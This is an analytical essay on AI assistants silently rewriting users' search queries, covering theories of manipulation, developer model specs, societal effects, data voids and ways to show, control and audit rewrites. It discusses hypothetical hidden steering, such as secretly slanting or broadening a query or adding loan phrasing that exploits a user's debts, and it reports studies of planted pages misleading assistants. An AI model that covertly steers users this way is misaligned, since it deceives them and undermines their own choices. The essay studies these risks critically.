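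This suggests asking two questions about any rewrite. Would the user endorse it if they saw it? Could they find out about it and undo it? Both questions draw on Susser and colleagues' account, which requires only that people could in principle reflect on their reasons and endorse them, not that they do so for every choice. Their definition of covert influence also depends on how easily a person could discover it.

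People should judge a rewrite before they read the answer, because the answer may sway their judgment. They should also see all the queries. Most people in Leung and Urminsky's survey liked the idea of a button that broadens searches, but some did not, so majority approval doesn't mean that every user would approve.

A user's satisfaction with a service doesn't necessarily mean they endorse what it does. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people to study how people let AI answer subjective personal questions for them, such as whether to leave a job. Many participants had not realised how often they did this, and they were unhappy about it once they saw the analysis. The study concerns reliance on AI rather than rewriting, and an unflattering label such as "oracle" may have encouraged some of the unhappiness, but the findings still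 suggest that people can keep using a service in a way they would dislike if they were aware of it.

### Five changes, from a typo to a new goal

The table applies both accounts of manipulation to five kinds of silent change. The philosophers did not discuss these cases themselves.

| Change | Example | Would the user endorse it? | If manipulation is hidden influence | If manipulation bypasses reasoning |
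|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected typo | "cafeine" becomes "caffeine" | Almost always | No | No |
| Resolved pronoun | "is it safe?" becomes "is caffeine safe?" | Yes, if the guess is right | No | No |
| Detail added from memory | A saved heart condition is added | Depends on the detail | Only if it targets a weakness | Only if it plays on a fear or desire |
| Presumption removed | "caffeine health risks" becomes "caffeine health benefits and risks" | Many would, some would not | Disputed | Probably not |
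| Changed subject or goal | A complaint about meeting notes becomes a search for an app's price | Usually not | Yes, if deliberate, hidden and exploitative | Only if it works by temptation or pressure |

Correcting a typo is harmless on any of these views. Miller and Record count spelling correction among autocomplete's benefits, and Susser and colleagues would find that it exploits no weakness. It can still cause problems for someone with an unusual surname, who may keep getting results for a more common spelling. Google's notice deals with that by letting people go back to what they typed.

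Resolving a pronoun carries a greater risk of error. If someone has asked about coffee and about a new medicine, the "it" in "is it safe?" could mean either. A wrong guess is a mistake rather than manipulation, and the user can often spot it from the answer. If the answer begins by discussing coffee, a user who meant the medicine can say so in their next message.

The first kind of change that can either help or manipulate a user is adding details from memory. A saved heart condition can improve a search about caffeine, but manipulators also need personal details. Susser and colleagues imagine a bank that targets high-interest loans at people who are desperate for money. Similarly, an assistant could remember a user's debts and add "instant approval" to a question about loans when "low interest" would serve the user better. A user who saw only a list of lenders could not tell which phrase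 the assistant had added.

Manipulation can be defined as hidden influence or as bypassing someone's reasoning. Under either definition, the loan search would be wrong if the developer had designed it to exploit the user's anxiety. The definitions would lead to different conclusions if the assistant announced what it was doing. Under the first, openly appealing to someone's desperation is at most a failed attempt at manipulation. Under the second, the announcement may make no difference, because the appeal could still bypass the user's reasoning.

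Changing the subject or goal is the most serious of the five because it can lead people towards ends they did not choose. A paid placement disguised as a search for the user's benefit would be a clear example. Susser and colleagues think manipulation undermines autonomy either in this way or by leading people to act for reasons that aren't their own. Most known cases of a changed subject or goal look more like errors. One model's confusion of Cesare Mori with Cesare Borgia was not an attempt to steer anyone, and as far as anyone has shown, Google was not trying to steer people when Gemini drew historically absurd soldiers. GPT-4's unwanted additions to image prompts also seem to have come from a poor guess about what people wanted.

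The most serious change is often easier to notice than a milder one. Someone who complains about meeting notes and gets a recommendation for an app can see that the conversation has moved on to shopping. Someone who asks about caffeine and gets an answer about caffeine can't tell from the topic whether the search was lopsided or the assistant deliberately balanced it. Whether users would accept a change is therefore a separate question from whether they would notice it, since they may easily discover a changed goal they reject but never learn of a broadened search they would accept.

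### Broadening a search in secret

The hardest of the five cases is the fourth, in which a system removes the user's presumption to get more balanced results. Leung and Urminsky did this in their experiments, and Microsoft's early AI version of Bing sometimes did it too. This rewriting may well improve people's beliefs, but like a rewrite that distorts them, it gives users, without their knowledge, different pages from the ones they asked for.

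Susser and colleagues don't clearly settle whether secretly broadening a query is manipulative. They judge nudges by whether they are hidden and whether they exploit a weakness or try to correct it. A nutrition label is open and corrective, so it is not manipulative. Putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it relies on a bias that diners don't notice. Secret broadening is hidden like the cafeteria layout but corrective like the label. Taken strictly, their definition requires exploitation, so broadening would not count as manipulation. But broadening also depends on people trusting the results and not checking what was searched, which someone could reasonably call a weakness.

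If manipulation means bypassing reasoning, broadening a query seems innocent, since it gives people more reasons to weigh. Miller and Record welcome changes that lead people to relevant information they would otherwise have missed. But their case for removing suggestions depends on leaving the results of a fully typed query alone, and secret broadening changes those results.

The paternalism objection is that it isn't the system's place to improve people's questions without asking. Susser and colleagues argue that even well-meant manipulation does harm, whatever the outcome, because it damages people's decision-making. Someone secretly steered into eating better is healthier, but no longer understands their own behaviour. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own flat even though a decorator might do it better. If secretly broadening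 a query isn't manipulation, this argument doesn't apply to it directly, but the person is still mistaken about what they looked up.

Few people care about the choice between synonyms in a search the way Scanlon cares about his furniture, but whether to ask about risks or about risks and benefits is part of the question itself. A coffee drinker who thinks caffeine is wonderful may search for its risks to hear the other side. A doctor may already know a drug's benefits and need only its side effects. Broadening either search would dilute the results, and a system can't tell from the query alone that the user had a good reason to keep it narrow.

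Another, more persuasive reply is that broadening leaves the decision to the user and gives them better material for it, unlike a system that pushes a conclusion. Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Responsible Opinion Formation on Debated Topics in Web Search*. They want search engines to help people engage with diverse viewpoints, not to guide them towards one.

Balance is not a neutral goal. Giving climate scientists and climate deniers equal space can create a false impression of an open debate, and showing only opposing views to people with strong opinions can entrench them further. The right mix may depend on both the topic and the person, so a system that broadens queries has to decide which questions are open and how much space each side deserves. If it does so silently, the user can't object to either decision. Rieger and colleagues discuss "boosting",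 which means teaching people skills such as recognising misinformation. Its benefits may last after the lesson ends, though its effect on how people form opinions through search is not yet well understood.

Broadening a query secretly gains very little if the user would accept it when told, because the assistant could mention in one sentence that it had also looked for benefits. If the user would refuse, an assistant that broadens the query secretly is overruling them. The people who would refuse may be those most attached to their beliefs, who have the most to gain from a wider search. But that argument for secrecy would equally justify a developer in hiding a slant towards whatever it believed to be correct, and users couldn't tell a hidden slant from hidden broadening.

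Susser and colleagues allow that manipulation could be justified to save someone whose life is in immediate danger, but even then an assistant seldom needs to hide anything. If a person describes the signs of a heart attack and asks for a herbal remedy, the assistant can search for emergency advice and tell them why. The cafeteria has no easy way to give each diner such an explanation. On balance, secretly broadening a query is a much smaller wrong than secretly slanting it, and telling the user about the broadening would remove most of what is wrong with it.

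### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should go beyond the specific instructions they receive while staying faithful to human intent. This permits a good deal of rewriting, but only if the result stays faithful to that intent.

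Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that bears most directly on secret broadening. OpenAI warns that a model that follows only the literal wording of instructions fails people in situations they had not anticipated. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which it regards as paternalistic or worse. OpenAI says the model may point out what the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

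That last rule exposes a weakness in the endorsement test. A developer or model has to predict whether the user would approve of the rewrite if they saw it, and can be too generous in that prediction. The rule counts against secretly balancing a directional query, but not against suggesting a broader search or running one and telling the user. Applying the rule to queries takes some interpretation, since a query is only a step towards an answer.

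According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article in the German trade publication KIberblick, OpenAI tells its models not to use saved personal context just because it is available. A model should distinguish what the user said from what the model inferred, and inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would be serious, the model should state its assumption or ask. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the payee's bank details have changed.

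By that standard, an assistant should mention that it took a heart condition into account, because health is sensitive. It could use a preference for vegan food with less explanation. Mowshowitz reads the guidance as telling models to work context in silently or naturally where possible, which suits the food preference better than the heart condition. KIberblick reports that a model should answer fully and accurately if a user asks how it used their context, but this helps only users who think to ask.

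OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an earlier revision, in August, that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. If an assistant removes such a premise from the query instead of correcting it openly in its answer, the user doesn't learn that there was anything to correct. On changed goals, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the October version, describes a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Paid additions to queries would be hard to reconcile with that commitment.

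According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's equivalent document, its constitution, emphasizes character and virtue more than rules of action. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. It also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would be uncomfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This comes close to the endorsement test, but it depends on the model's willingness to disclose rather than the user's consent. A model convinced that it was helping might be comfortable disclosing that it had broadened a search and still never mention it.

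Both companies therefore leave room for silent help with wording and are wary of hidden influence, but the boundary between the two is less clear. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases, such as secretly broadening a query. The rules also describe only how models should behave. As KIberblick notes, OpenAI acknowledges that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

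## Effects on what a society knows and agrees on

Query rewrites that barely affect one person could still matter across millions of people, and their effects might add up in three ways. A single rewriter could push everyone in the same direction. Rewrites could also match what each person already believes, leaving people with less evidence in common. And search suggestions could reinforce themselves, because suggesting a search makes it more popular. Most of the evidence concerns the pages and answers that systems return, since nobody can run an experiment on a whole society's beliefs.

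### Why a shared slant adds up and random errors don't

Suppose a million people ask an assistant about an issue, and it turns 10% of their requests into one-sided queries. Suppose each of those queries moves a person's belief by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. That is about the gap Leung and Urminsky found between people who secretly got results about a food's benefits and people who got results about its risks. If every slant points the same way, the average belief moves by

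0.10 × 0.7 = 0.07 points

If each slant is equally likely to point either way, the shifts almost cancel out. The affected individuals still move by 0.7 points, but the average for the million people would typically move by only about 0.0002 points. This change in the average shrinks as more people ask, whereas the shared slant moves the average by 0.07 points however many people ask.

These numbers are only an illustration. The 10% is invented, and 0.7 points is high because it measures the gap between two opposite slants rather than between a slanted query and a neutral one. The calculation also covers only people who ask, just after they read the answer. If a fifth of the population asked and 15% of the effect lasted, the population average would move by 0.002 points.

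Still, a small shift can matter when opinion is evenly divided. If ratings were as spread out as in Leung and Urminsky's experiment, a shift of 0.07 points would turn a 50–50 split into roughly 51.4–48.6. That change of about 1.4 percentage points is similar to the one percentage point that eight weeks of covert argument produced.

The best evidence that rewriters change queries in similar ways comes from shopping, where ChatGPT tends to add well-known brands to its queries. On politics, researchers have measured search results and chatbot answers rather than the rewritten queries. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) used automated browsers to ask four search engines and two chatbots neutral questions, such as who to vote for, before the 2024 European and American elections. In Europe, all four search engines and ChatGPT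 mentioned radical-right parties and politicians more than any other group. The search engines did so more than polls, past election results or news coverage would predict.

In the United States, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters. Excluding the economy, the share was 62%. Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo offered a more even mix. Some slants can therefore be common to several companies' systems, while others appear only in Google's. Mentions of the radical right were not necessarily endorsements, since many came from news stories that may have been critical.

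### What the theory of monoculture adds

Algorithmic monoculture means using one algorithm for every decision of a certain kind. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out a region that grows only one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared ranking that is more accurate. The firms hire in random order, and the second chooses from the remaining candidates.

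If both firms use the shared ranking, the second firm hires the next candidate on the same list, so a mistake in the list can affect both hires. The second firm's own ranking would have been less accurate, but it would have added an independent judgement. For example, suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1. A firm's own ranking is correct half the time and random otherwise, while the shared ranking is correct 53% of the time and random otherwise. Each firm does better with the shared ranking, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, their two hires are worth 4.53 in total on average, compared with 4.54 if both had used their own rankings.

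The loss in that example is tiny, and later work suggests that it usually is. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, also find monoculture less of a problem than critics suppose. They object that models like the one above assume people make independent mistakes, when people share a culture and many biases. Users who choose their own search words can likewise share a slant without a rewriter, as Leung and Urminsky found with caffeine.

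Search also differs from hiring in that any number of people can read the same page, while two firms can't hire the same person, so the result about hiring does not carry over directly. The loss of independent attempts might still carry over. If a thousand people look up a question in their own words, a few may find a useful page that the others miss, and tell them about it, but if one rewriter turns all thousand requests into the same query, everyone may miss that page.

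Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it explores too little. A system that always picks what looks best now may never learn that an overlooked option is better. A query rewriter could have this problem if it kept using wording that had worked before. Individual users have little reason to accept a worse search today so that other people get better ones later.

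A single system can contain variety, though. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring with 1,000 candidates. The best results came from a shared ranking that averaged all the firms' separate judgements. Results were slightly worse when each firm used its own judgements, and somewhat worse than that with an ordinary shared ranking. An assistant that sends several queries could gain in a similar way, but only if the queries really differ.

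### How much the services differ

If every service found the same pages, a common slant would be hard to avoid. Researchers often measure the overlap between two lists of pages with Jaccard similarity, the number of pages the lists share divided by the number of distinct pages across both. Two lists of ten pages with three in common score 3/17, or about 0.18.

In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared the sources from ordinary Google Search, Google's AI Overviews and its Gemini model for 11,500 queries. They also ran a sample of 100 queries twice on each system.

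| Comparison | Average Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| AI Overviews and Google Search | 0.18 |
| Gemini and Google Search | 0.16 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 |
| Google Search, same query twice | 0.78 |
| AI Overviews, same query twice | 0.66 |
| Gemini, same query twice | 0.46 |

Google makes all three systems, yet they mostly cite different pages. Trivial edits to a query, such as changing "what is" to "what's", affected AI Overviews more than ordinary search. Low overlap isn't new, however. Google's ordinary results overlapped even less with Bing's than with those of Google's AI services, but few people used Bing.

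Services from different companies may overlap even less. *Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) found an average similarity of 0.008 among ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity, and 85% of the pairs compared had no cited page in common. The test used only 15 questions, all about software for tracking brands in AI answers, and Tannenbaum's own company is in that business.

Answers to the same question vary too. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, put 200 questions that call for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, asking each question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States. When the same service answered the same question twice, it put a different item first 32% of the time. Switching services changed the answer more than asking the same one again. For example, when asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT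 and Gemini named Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never mentioned it and always gave the same three other sports.

ChatGPT also varied its queries, using the same one for all 50 repeats in only 2 of 400 combinations of question and country, compared with 298 for Perplexity. But differences in the query explain only a little of the variation in the answers. Even when two ChatGPT answers came from the same query and cited the same websites, their lists had an average similarity score of 0.82, where 1 means identical.

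These measurements make it less likely that one algorithm is choosing the same evidence for everyone. Some of each service's errors are random, so they should partly cancel out across its users, and one company's mistakes need not reach another's customers. But different pages can carry the same message, so two lists of ten pages about the dangers of caffeine could have a similarity of zero and still push readers the same way. Grossman and colleagues also found that 33.4% of AI Overviews on debate questions began by taking a side, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. If the overviews on a question take the same side each time, they share a slant even when their sources differ.

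The low overlap lends some support to the worry about fragmentation, since people who ask the same question often read different pages. But those pages may agree on the facts, and chance differences are as likely between two people with the same politics as between two opponents. Query rewriting would divide people into opposing groups only if the differences in what they read depended on what they already believe.

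### Different evidence for different people

An average can hide this kind of division. Suppose a country has two equal camps, and 10% of the requests from each become queries that favour its own view. If each of those queries moves the user's belief by 0.7 points, the camps' average beliefs move 0.07 points in opposite directions. The national average does not change, but the gap between the camps grows by 0.14 points.

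Such a slant could come from the user's request. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna mostly searched for the wrong name a user had suggested, so two users with different guesses would probably see different evidence. The slant could also come from personal memory, which ChatGPT can use when it writes queries.

The closest direct measurement concerns models' memory of their users. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) asked six OpenAI and Anthropic models five questions about the 2026 American midterm elections, in 3,000 trials. Before each question, the model usually received a short note about the user, such as "The user identifies as a Republican." Every model got the same ten search results for a given question. Three each came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and the tenth contained a false claim or conspiracy theory.

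A note that the user liked a particular publisher had the largest effect, making that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. The note about being a Republican shifted those citations to the right, equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. The note about being a Democrat shifted them to the left by less than a third as much, which could be due to chance. A note that the user kept a houseplant made no detectable difference.

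Another note told the model that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. It raised the share of answers citing the misleading articles by an average of 6.3 percentage points, mostly because of one model. Claude Opus 5.5 cited them in 54% of answers with the note and 24% without it, while the three OpenAI models never cited them. Even when a citation accompanies a correction, it leads the user to the article.

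Hagar kept the search results fixed, so the experiment tested how models choose among pages, not how they word queries. No published experiment seems to have measured whether saved memories give people with different politics different queries on the same issue. The effect could be larger than the one Hagar found, because a slanted query can keep opposing pages out of the results. It could be smaller if a user's politics don't affect how models search.

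### Suggestions that raise their own counts

A search suggestion can create its own evidence of popularity. Suppose two questions about caffeine are equally popular, and a search engine happens to list one of them first. If 20% of people accept the top suggestion and the other 80% split evenly between the two questions, the top question gets 20 + 40 = 60 of every 100 searches. The engine then records a 60-to-40 lead, which seems to justify listing that question first.

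If the people who ignored the suggestion keep splitting evenly, the ratio stays at 60 to 40. If they follow the trend instead, perhaps because the top question is now in the news, it would get 20 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 searches in the next round, then about 74, and would eventually approach 100.

*Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* (Hiemstra, 2020) describes a destructive feedback loop in which people may click an offensive suggestion because it shocks or confuses them, and the search engine counts the click as interest. Hiemstra cites figures on searches for "are Jews evil", which Google stopped suggesting in 2016. In the year after the removal, people asked roughly 10% fewer questions of this kind than in the year before it.

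If removing the suggestion caused the whole drop, the suggestion had led to about a tenth of those searches, and people would have typed the rest anyway. But this comparison has no control group, and news coverage of the removal could have increased or reduced the searches.

Hiemstra built some search suggestions from the text of links on web pages instead of past queries, so searches prompted by suggestions don't directly generate new suggestions. Once people had typed two words, this method predicted their full query better than one based on past queries, but it did worse when they had typed less. People can manipulate links too, so it would not keep out all misinformation.

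Silent rewriting can't attract clicks in this way because users don't see the new query. It could still create a slower feedback loop if a company trains its rewriter on what users read, because earlier rewrites helped determine which pages users could choose from. The strength of such a loop in an AI assistant is unknown.

### Phrases that lead to bad pages

Some search phrases return mostly poor or planted pages because hardly anyone else has written about them. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) names this problem and describes several examples. In the most serious one, Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in South Carolina in 2015, wrote that he had typed "black on white crime" into Google. The first site he visited belonged to a white supremacist group. Few people outside such groups used the phrase on their websites, so a search for it mostly found the groups' pages.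 News coverage of the murders later added better pages to the results, and white nationalists began promoting a different phrase.

Breaking news can also create a void. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, people flooded social media with posts linking the town to the left-wing movement Antifa. Within hours, those posts had influenced the first page of search results and put "Antifa" into the search suggestions. In a more trivial case, Grossman and colleagues found an AI Overview that named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that had not yet taken place. Of the sources it cited, only a post by a satirical sports account contained that claim. The query was about who had won, which implied that the fight was over.

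Serious data voids seem to be rare. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, tested 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media. They classified between 0.44% and 1.16% of the results pages as low-quality data voids, 29 to 58 times as many as Google had marked with a quality warning. These weren't typical searches, because many came from posts urging people to look something up.

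Rewriting a query can lead people out of a data void by replacing a loaded phrase with ordinary words, such as changing "engineered famine", an example from Aslett and colleagues' study, to "famine". It can also lead people into a void. Suppose someone describes a child's poor sleep at length and mentions a supplement they saw on a forum. If the assistant searches only for the brand name, it may find nothing except the seller's own pages. Sending several queries would not help if they all contained the name.

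*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) tested three assistants on 56 harmless false stories, each invented for the study and published on a single page. The assistants used, cited or linked to the planted page in 31% of answers. When they used or cited it, they included a warning only 26.8% of the time. Asking sceptically made little difference. The study deliberately used subjects with little or no competing material, so the 31% does not apply to ordinary questions.

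Some of the stories used an odd name for something familiar, such as "dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A rewriter that matched the odd name to the standard term could search for that term and find plenty of reliable pages, but a completely invented term has no standard equivalent to search for.

Planted pages appear less often in answers about better-known subjects. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots had repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network in 33% of answers to relevant questions. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025). Alyukov and colleagues attribute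 these references to gaps in the available information, not to successful manipulation of the chatbots.

### How better queries could spread accurate information

Rewrites that lean the same way for every user can also make beliefs more accurate on average. If 10% of requests contain a false presumption, and a rewrite moves each of those people 0.7 points closer to the truth, the average moves 0.07 points closer. A company can make such a change once for all its users, instead of waiting for millions of people to learn how to search. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about hiring, where bias may be easier to find and fix in one algorithm than in many that interact.

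Good query rewriting would probably be most helpful to people who don't know the technical vocabulary, so it could narrow the gap between what specialists and everyone else can find. It could also give people with opposing views some of the same evidence if it removed the slant from their queries, as Microsoft's early AI version of Bing sometimes did.

An assistant that finds more relevant pages doesn't necessarily find more reliable ones. Grossman and colleagues checked the sources returned for questions about American politicians against a set of credibility ratings, which covered about half of those sources. Sites with questionable ratings made up 10.6% of the sources in ordinary search, 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. Sites with the lowest rating made up less than 1% in every case, so most of the difference came from sites of middling credibility.

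## Showing, checking and regulating the rewriting

An assistant could show people the queries it ran, let them edit the wording, or ask what they meant before searching. All of these take some effort from the user, and experiments suggest that many people won't make that effort. Audits and laws instead rely on researchers and regulators, who often can't see the queries.

### What users can see

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, a workplace assistant, lists an answer's sources and the exact queries it sent to Bing. Microsoft added the list of queries after customers showed strong interest in seeing them. The list stays in the conversation for only 24 hours, and people who use Copilot inside Word or PowerPoint don't get it. An organisation's administrators can also search and audit the queries.

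In one of Microsoft's examples, an employee mentions that their company may buy a firm called Fabrikam and asks about its finances and strategy. Copilot searches for "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". The employee can see these queries and check that neither mentions the possible purchase, which matters because some of the data protections that cover the conversation don't apply to queries sent to Bing. Seeing the queries would also help users spot a slanted search. Someone who asked whether Fabrikam was a good buy and saw only "Fabrikam problems" would know to ask for a search on the firm's strengths too.

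ChatGPT's help page doesn't describe any way to see the queries. If a result looks wrong, OpenAI suggests asking for another search with a specific source, date or location. Researchers have recorded queries from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity, but those services may not show them to every user. Google uses worked examples to explain how fan-out works, but these don't show people what it searched for in their own case.

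Academic search tools tend to show only part of how they turn a question into a search. Tay noticed that Web of Science, Scopus AI, EBSCO, scite and Primo all show the keyword search their AI wrote. But Web of Science and Scopus AI can also run a vector search, and they don't show the text used for it.

Tay says there is no conspiracy to hide invented text from users, though he jokes that he has uncovered one. His own reaction shows why displaying that text could cause trouble. When he imagines seeing the passage about Google Scholar, he protests that he never said it was insufficient and that he wanted to find out whether it was. Tay knows how these tools work, but a student might mistake the passage for the tool's conclusion and remember it even if the pages the tool found contradicted it.

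Hiding the passage completely is also a problem, because nobody can then tell whether it favored one side. A tool could instead state that it searched for pages resembling an invented answer, and put the passage behind a link with a warning that it may be false.

### Whether people would read the queries

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people read the queries an assistant displays, or whether reading them changes what they believe. The closest evidence is about how sources are displayed. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) showed 394 people sources in one of four designs: a list that opened on request, cards that appeared when the pointer hovered over a citation, a list below the answer, or a sidebar lined up with the text. People hovered over sources much more when the design made the sources prominent, but they rarely clicked on any.

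The prominent designs initially reduced how much people learned and how interested they were, and the benefits appeared only as people used more of the sources. The sidebar was the only design that increased how much people's agreement changed, so a company that adds a display to make its assistant more transparent may also change how persuasive its answers are.

Showing queries could work better than showing sources, since reading "caffeine health risks" takes a second and requires no click. But the reader has to notice that the wording leaves out the benefits. Knowing about a bias may not be enough to resist it, since warnings about slanted writing suggestions failed. A query that looks sensible could also make people trust an answer more than they should. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which explanations made people rely more on AI answers,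 while sources helped them reject wrong ones. A displayed query might have either effect.

Showing every query is also impractical for a deep research tool that runs dozens of them. The tool could show only the queries that changed the meaning of the user's question, for example by adding a brand name or a fact from memory. Somebody would then have to decide which changes count, and a model that slanted a query without detecting the slant would probably not flag it.

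### Letting people change the search

Google's notice about corrected spelling is a good model for giving people control. An assistant could show an editable list of its queries below the answer, with a button to search again. Users who don't care could ignore the list, and nobody would have to wait for an approval screen. But users would see the queries only after the answer may have influenced them.

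A "search exactly this" option would preserve the person's own words but often give worse results, as the medical searches in *DeepRetrieval* showed. A sensible compromise is to run the person's original query alongside the rewrites, which adds one query, and to give its results extra weight when merging the lists.

Most of the controls that companies document are cruder. Microsoft lets people switch off web content in part of Copilot, which prevents slanted web searches only by stopping all of them. OpenAI advises users to ask for a new search, which gives them more say, but ChatGPT still writes the query.

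### When asking helps

An assistant can also ask a question before it searches. Zheng and colleagues tested how this affects the way people treat the answer. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Half got a recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. One of the three recommendations was sound, and the other two each broke a written requirement the participant had been given.

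In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant could ask whether the person wanted to fit it themselves or have someone do it. A faulty answer could still suggest an option that fit that preference but took longer than a week.

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking, wrote fewer follow-up requests and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a mistake if a question had covered that part of the decision. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a survey about trust would not have detected the change.

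The questions also shaped the answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of a better-tailored recommendation. A better fit justifies satisfaction, but not a missed deadline. Most participants didn't see themselves as careless, since 143 of the 180 reported that they always or often compare options and check details when they work with AI.

A small pilot for the study suggests that a slanted search would be even harder to catch. Of 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a claim that contradicted its source. An answer based on one-sided pages can meet every requirement and match all its sources.

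Studies reviewed by Zheng and colleagues found that good clarifying questions lead people to explore more and search better, while poor ones hinder them. Asking makes most sense when two readings of a query need different pages and a wrong guess could do harm. If "is it safe?" could refer to either coffee or a new medicine, the assistant should ask which one the user means. If the query is "football", it can search for both sports.

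A clarifying question can also be slanted. "Are you more worried about your heart or your sleep?" implies that caffeine is a problem and limits the choice to two kinds of risk. "Do you want to know about benefits as well as risks?" lets the person choose how broad the search should be. An assistant that asks should still show what it searched for, because people seem to become less wary once they have answered.

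### Teaching people to search

Another approach is to encourage searchers to think critically through the suggestions they see. In 2018, Yamamoto and Yamamoto proposed query priming, which adds search suggestions containing words likely to prompt such thinking. Someone who types "caffeine" might see "caffeine evidence". This uses the influence of autocomplete for a better purpose and leaves people free to ignore the suggestions. It can't work if an assistant writes the query out of sight, unless the assistant suggests such queries after its answer.

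In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that coaches people while they search. They gave each of 261 people one of three medical questions: whether antioxidants help with female infertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction, a stretching treatment, helps with low back pain. According to systematic reviews, only melatonin works.

One group had ordinary search results. A second group also had an AI summary, which the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer. The third had the same misleading summary plus a "copilot" that refused to answer the question and taught people how to judge sources, for example by checking what other sites report about them.

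| What people had | Opened at least one result | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | 85.2% | 65.9% |
| Search results and a wrong summary | 64.2% | 43.2% |
| Search results, a wrong summary and the copilot | 42.4% | 52.2% |

The summary clearly did harm, but the evidence that the copilot reduced that harm is weak. Bink and colleagues suggest that it may have, because the copilot group's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the group with search results alone. The copilot group was nearly 14 points less accurate, however, and the difference missed significance only under the strict threshold the researchers had set for testing several hypotheses (p = 0.043, when they required 0.0125). The copilot group's nine-point gain over the group with the summary alone could be due to chance, given groups of 81 and 92 people.

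The copilot seems to have used up time that people might have spent reading. They talked to it for about three minutes on average, usually before their first search, in a study meant to last seven. Some enjoyed being made to think, but others just wanted an answer, and one complained that the copilot "asked too many questions instead of just giving me results".

The experiment also found a bias that the summaries didn't cause. Results whose previews gave only a "yes" answer were about twice as common as those that gave only a "no", but they drew 56.0% of people's first clicks, compared with 1.8% for the "no" results. People were also more accurate when the correct answer was yes. They were right 89.4% of the time about melatonin, which does work, and 41.7% and 32.6% of the time about the treatments that don't.

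The copilot could not have pointed this out, because it had no access to people's queries or results. An assistant that runs the search has that access, so it could detect that "does traction help back pain" returned mostly positive pages and add a search for trials that found no benefit. That takes the user much less effort than a three-minute lesson, but it relies on the same system that may have slanted the search.

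Users also want a way to complain about harmful autocomplete suggestions. In interviews described by Information Matters, 20 regular search engine users wanted updates on their reports and an explanation of the outcome. They often asked for personal controls too, such as word filters. Similar settings could let users tell an assistant not to add brand names or saved health details to its searches. A report button would help less with silent rewriting, since people can't report a query they never saw.

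### How to audit a rewriter

An outside audit doesn't rely on users noticing anything. A simple audit would send an assistant the same question with opposite presumptions, such as "is caffeine good for me?" and "is caffeine bad for me?", along with a neutral version. Auditors would use fresh conversations with memory switched off and keep the location fixed. They would also repeat each wording many times, because assistants vary their queries from one run to the next.

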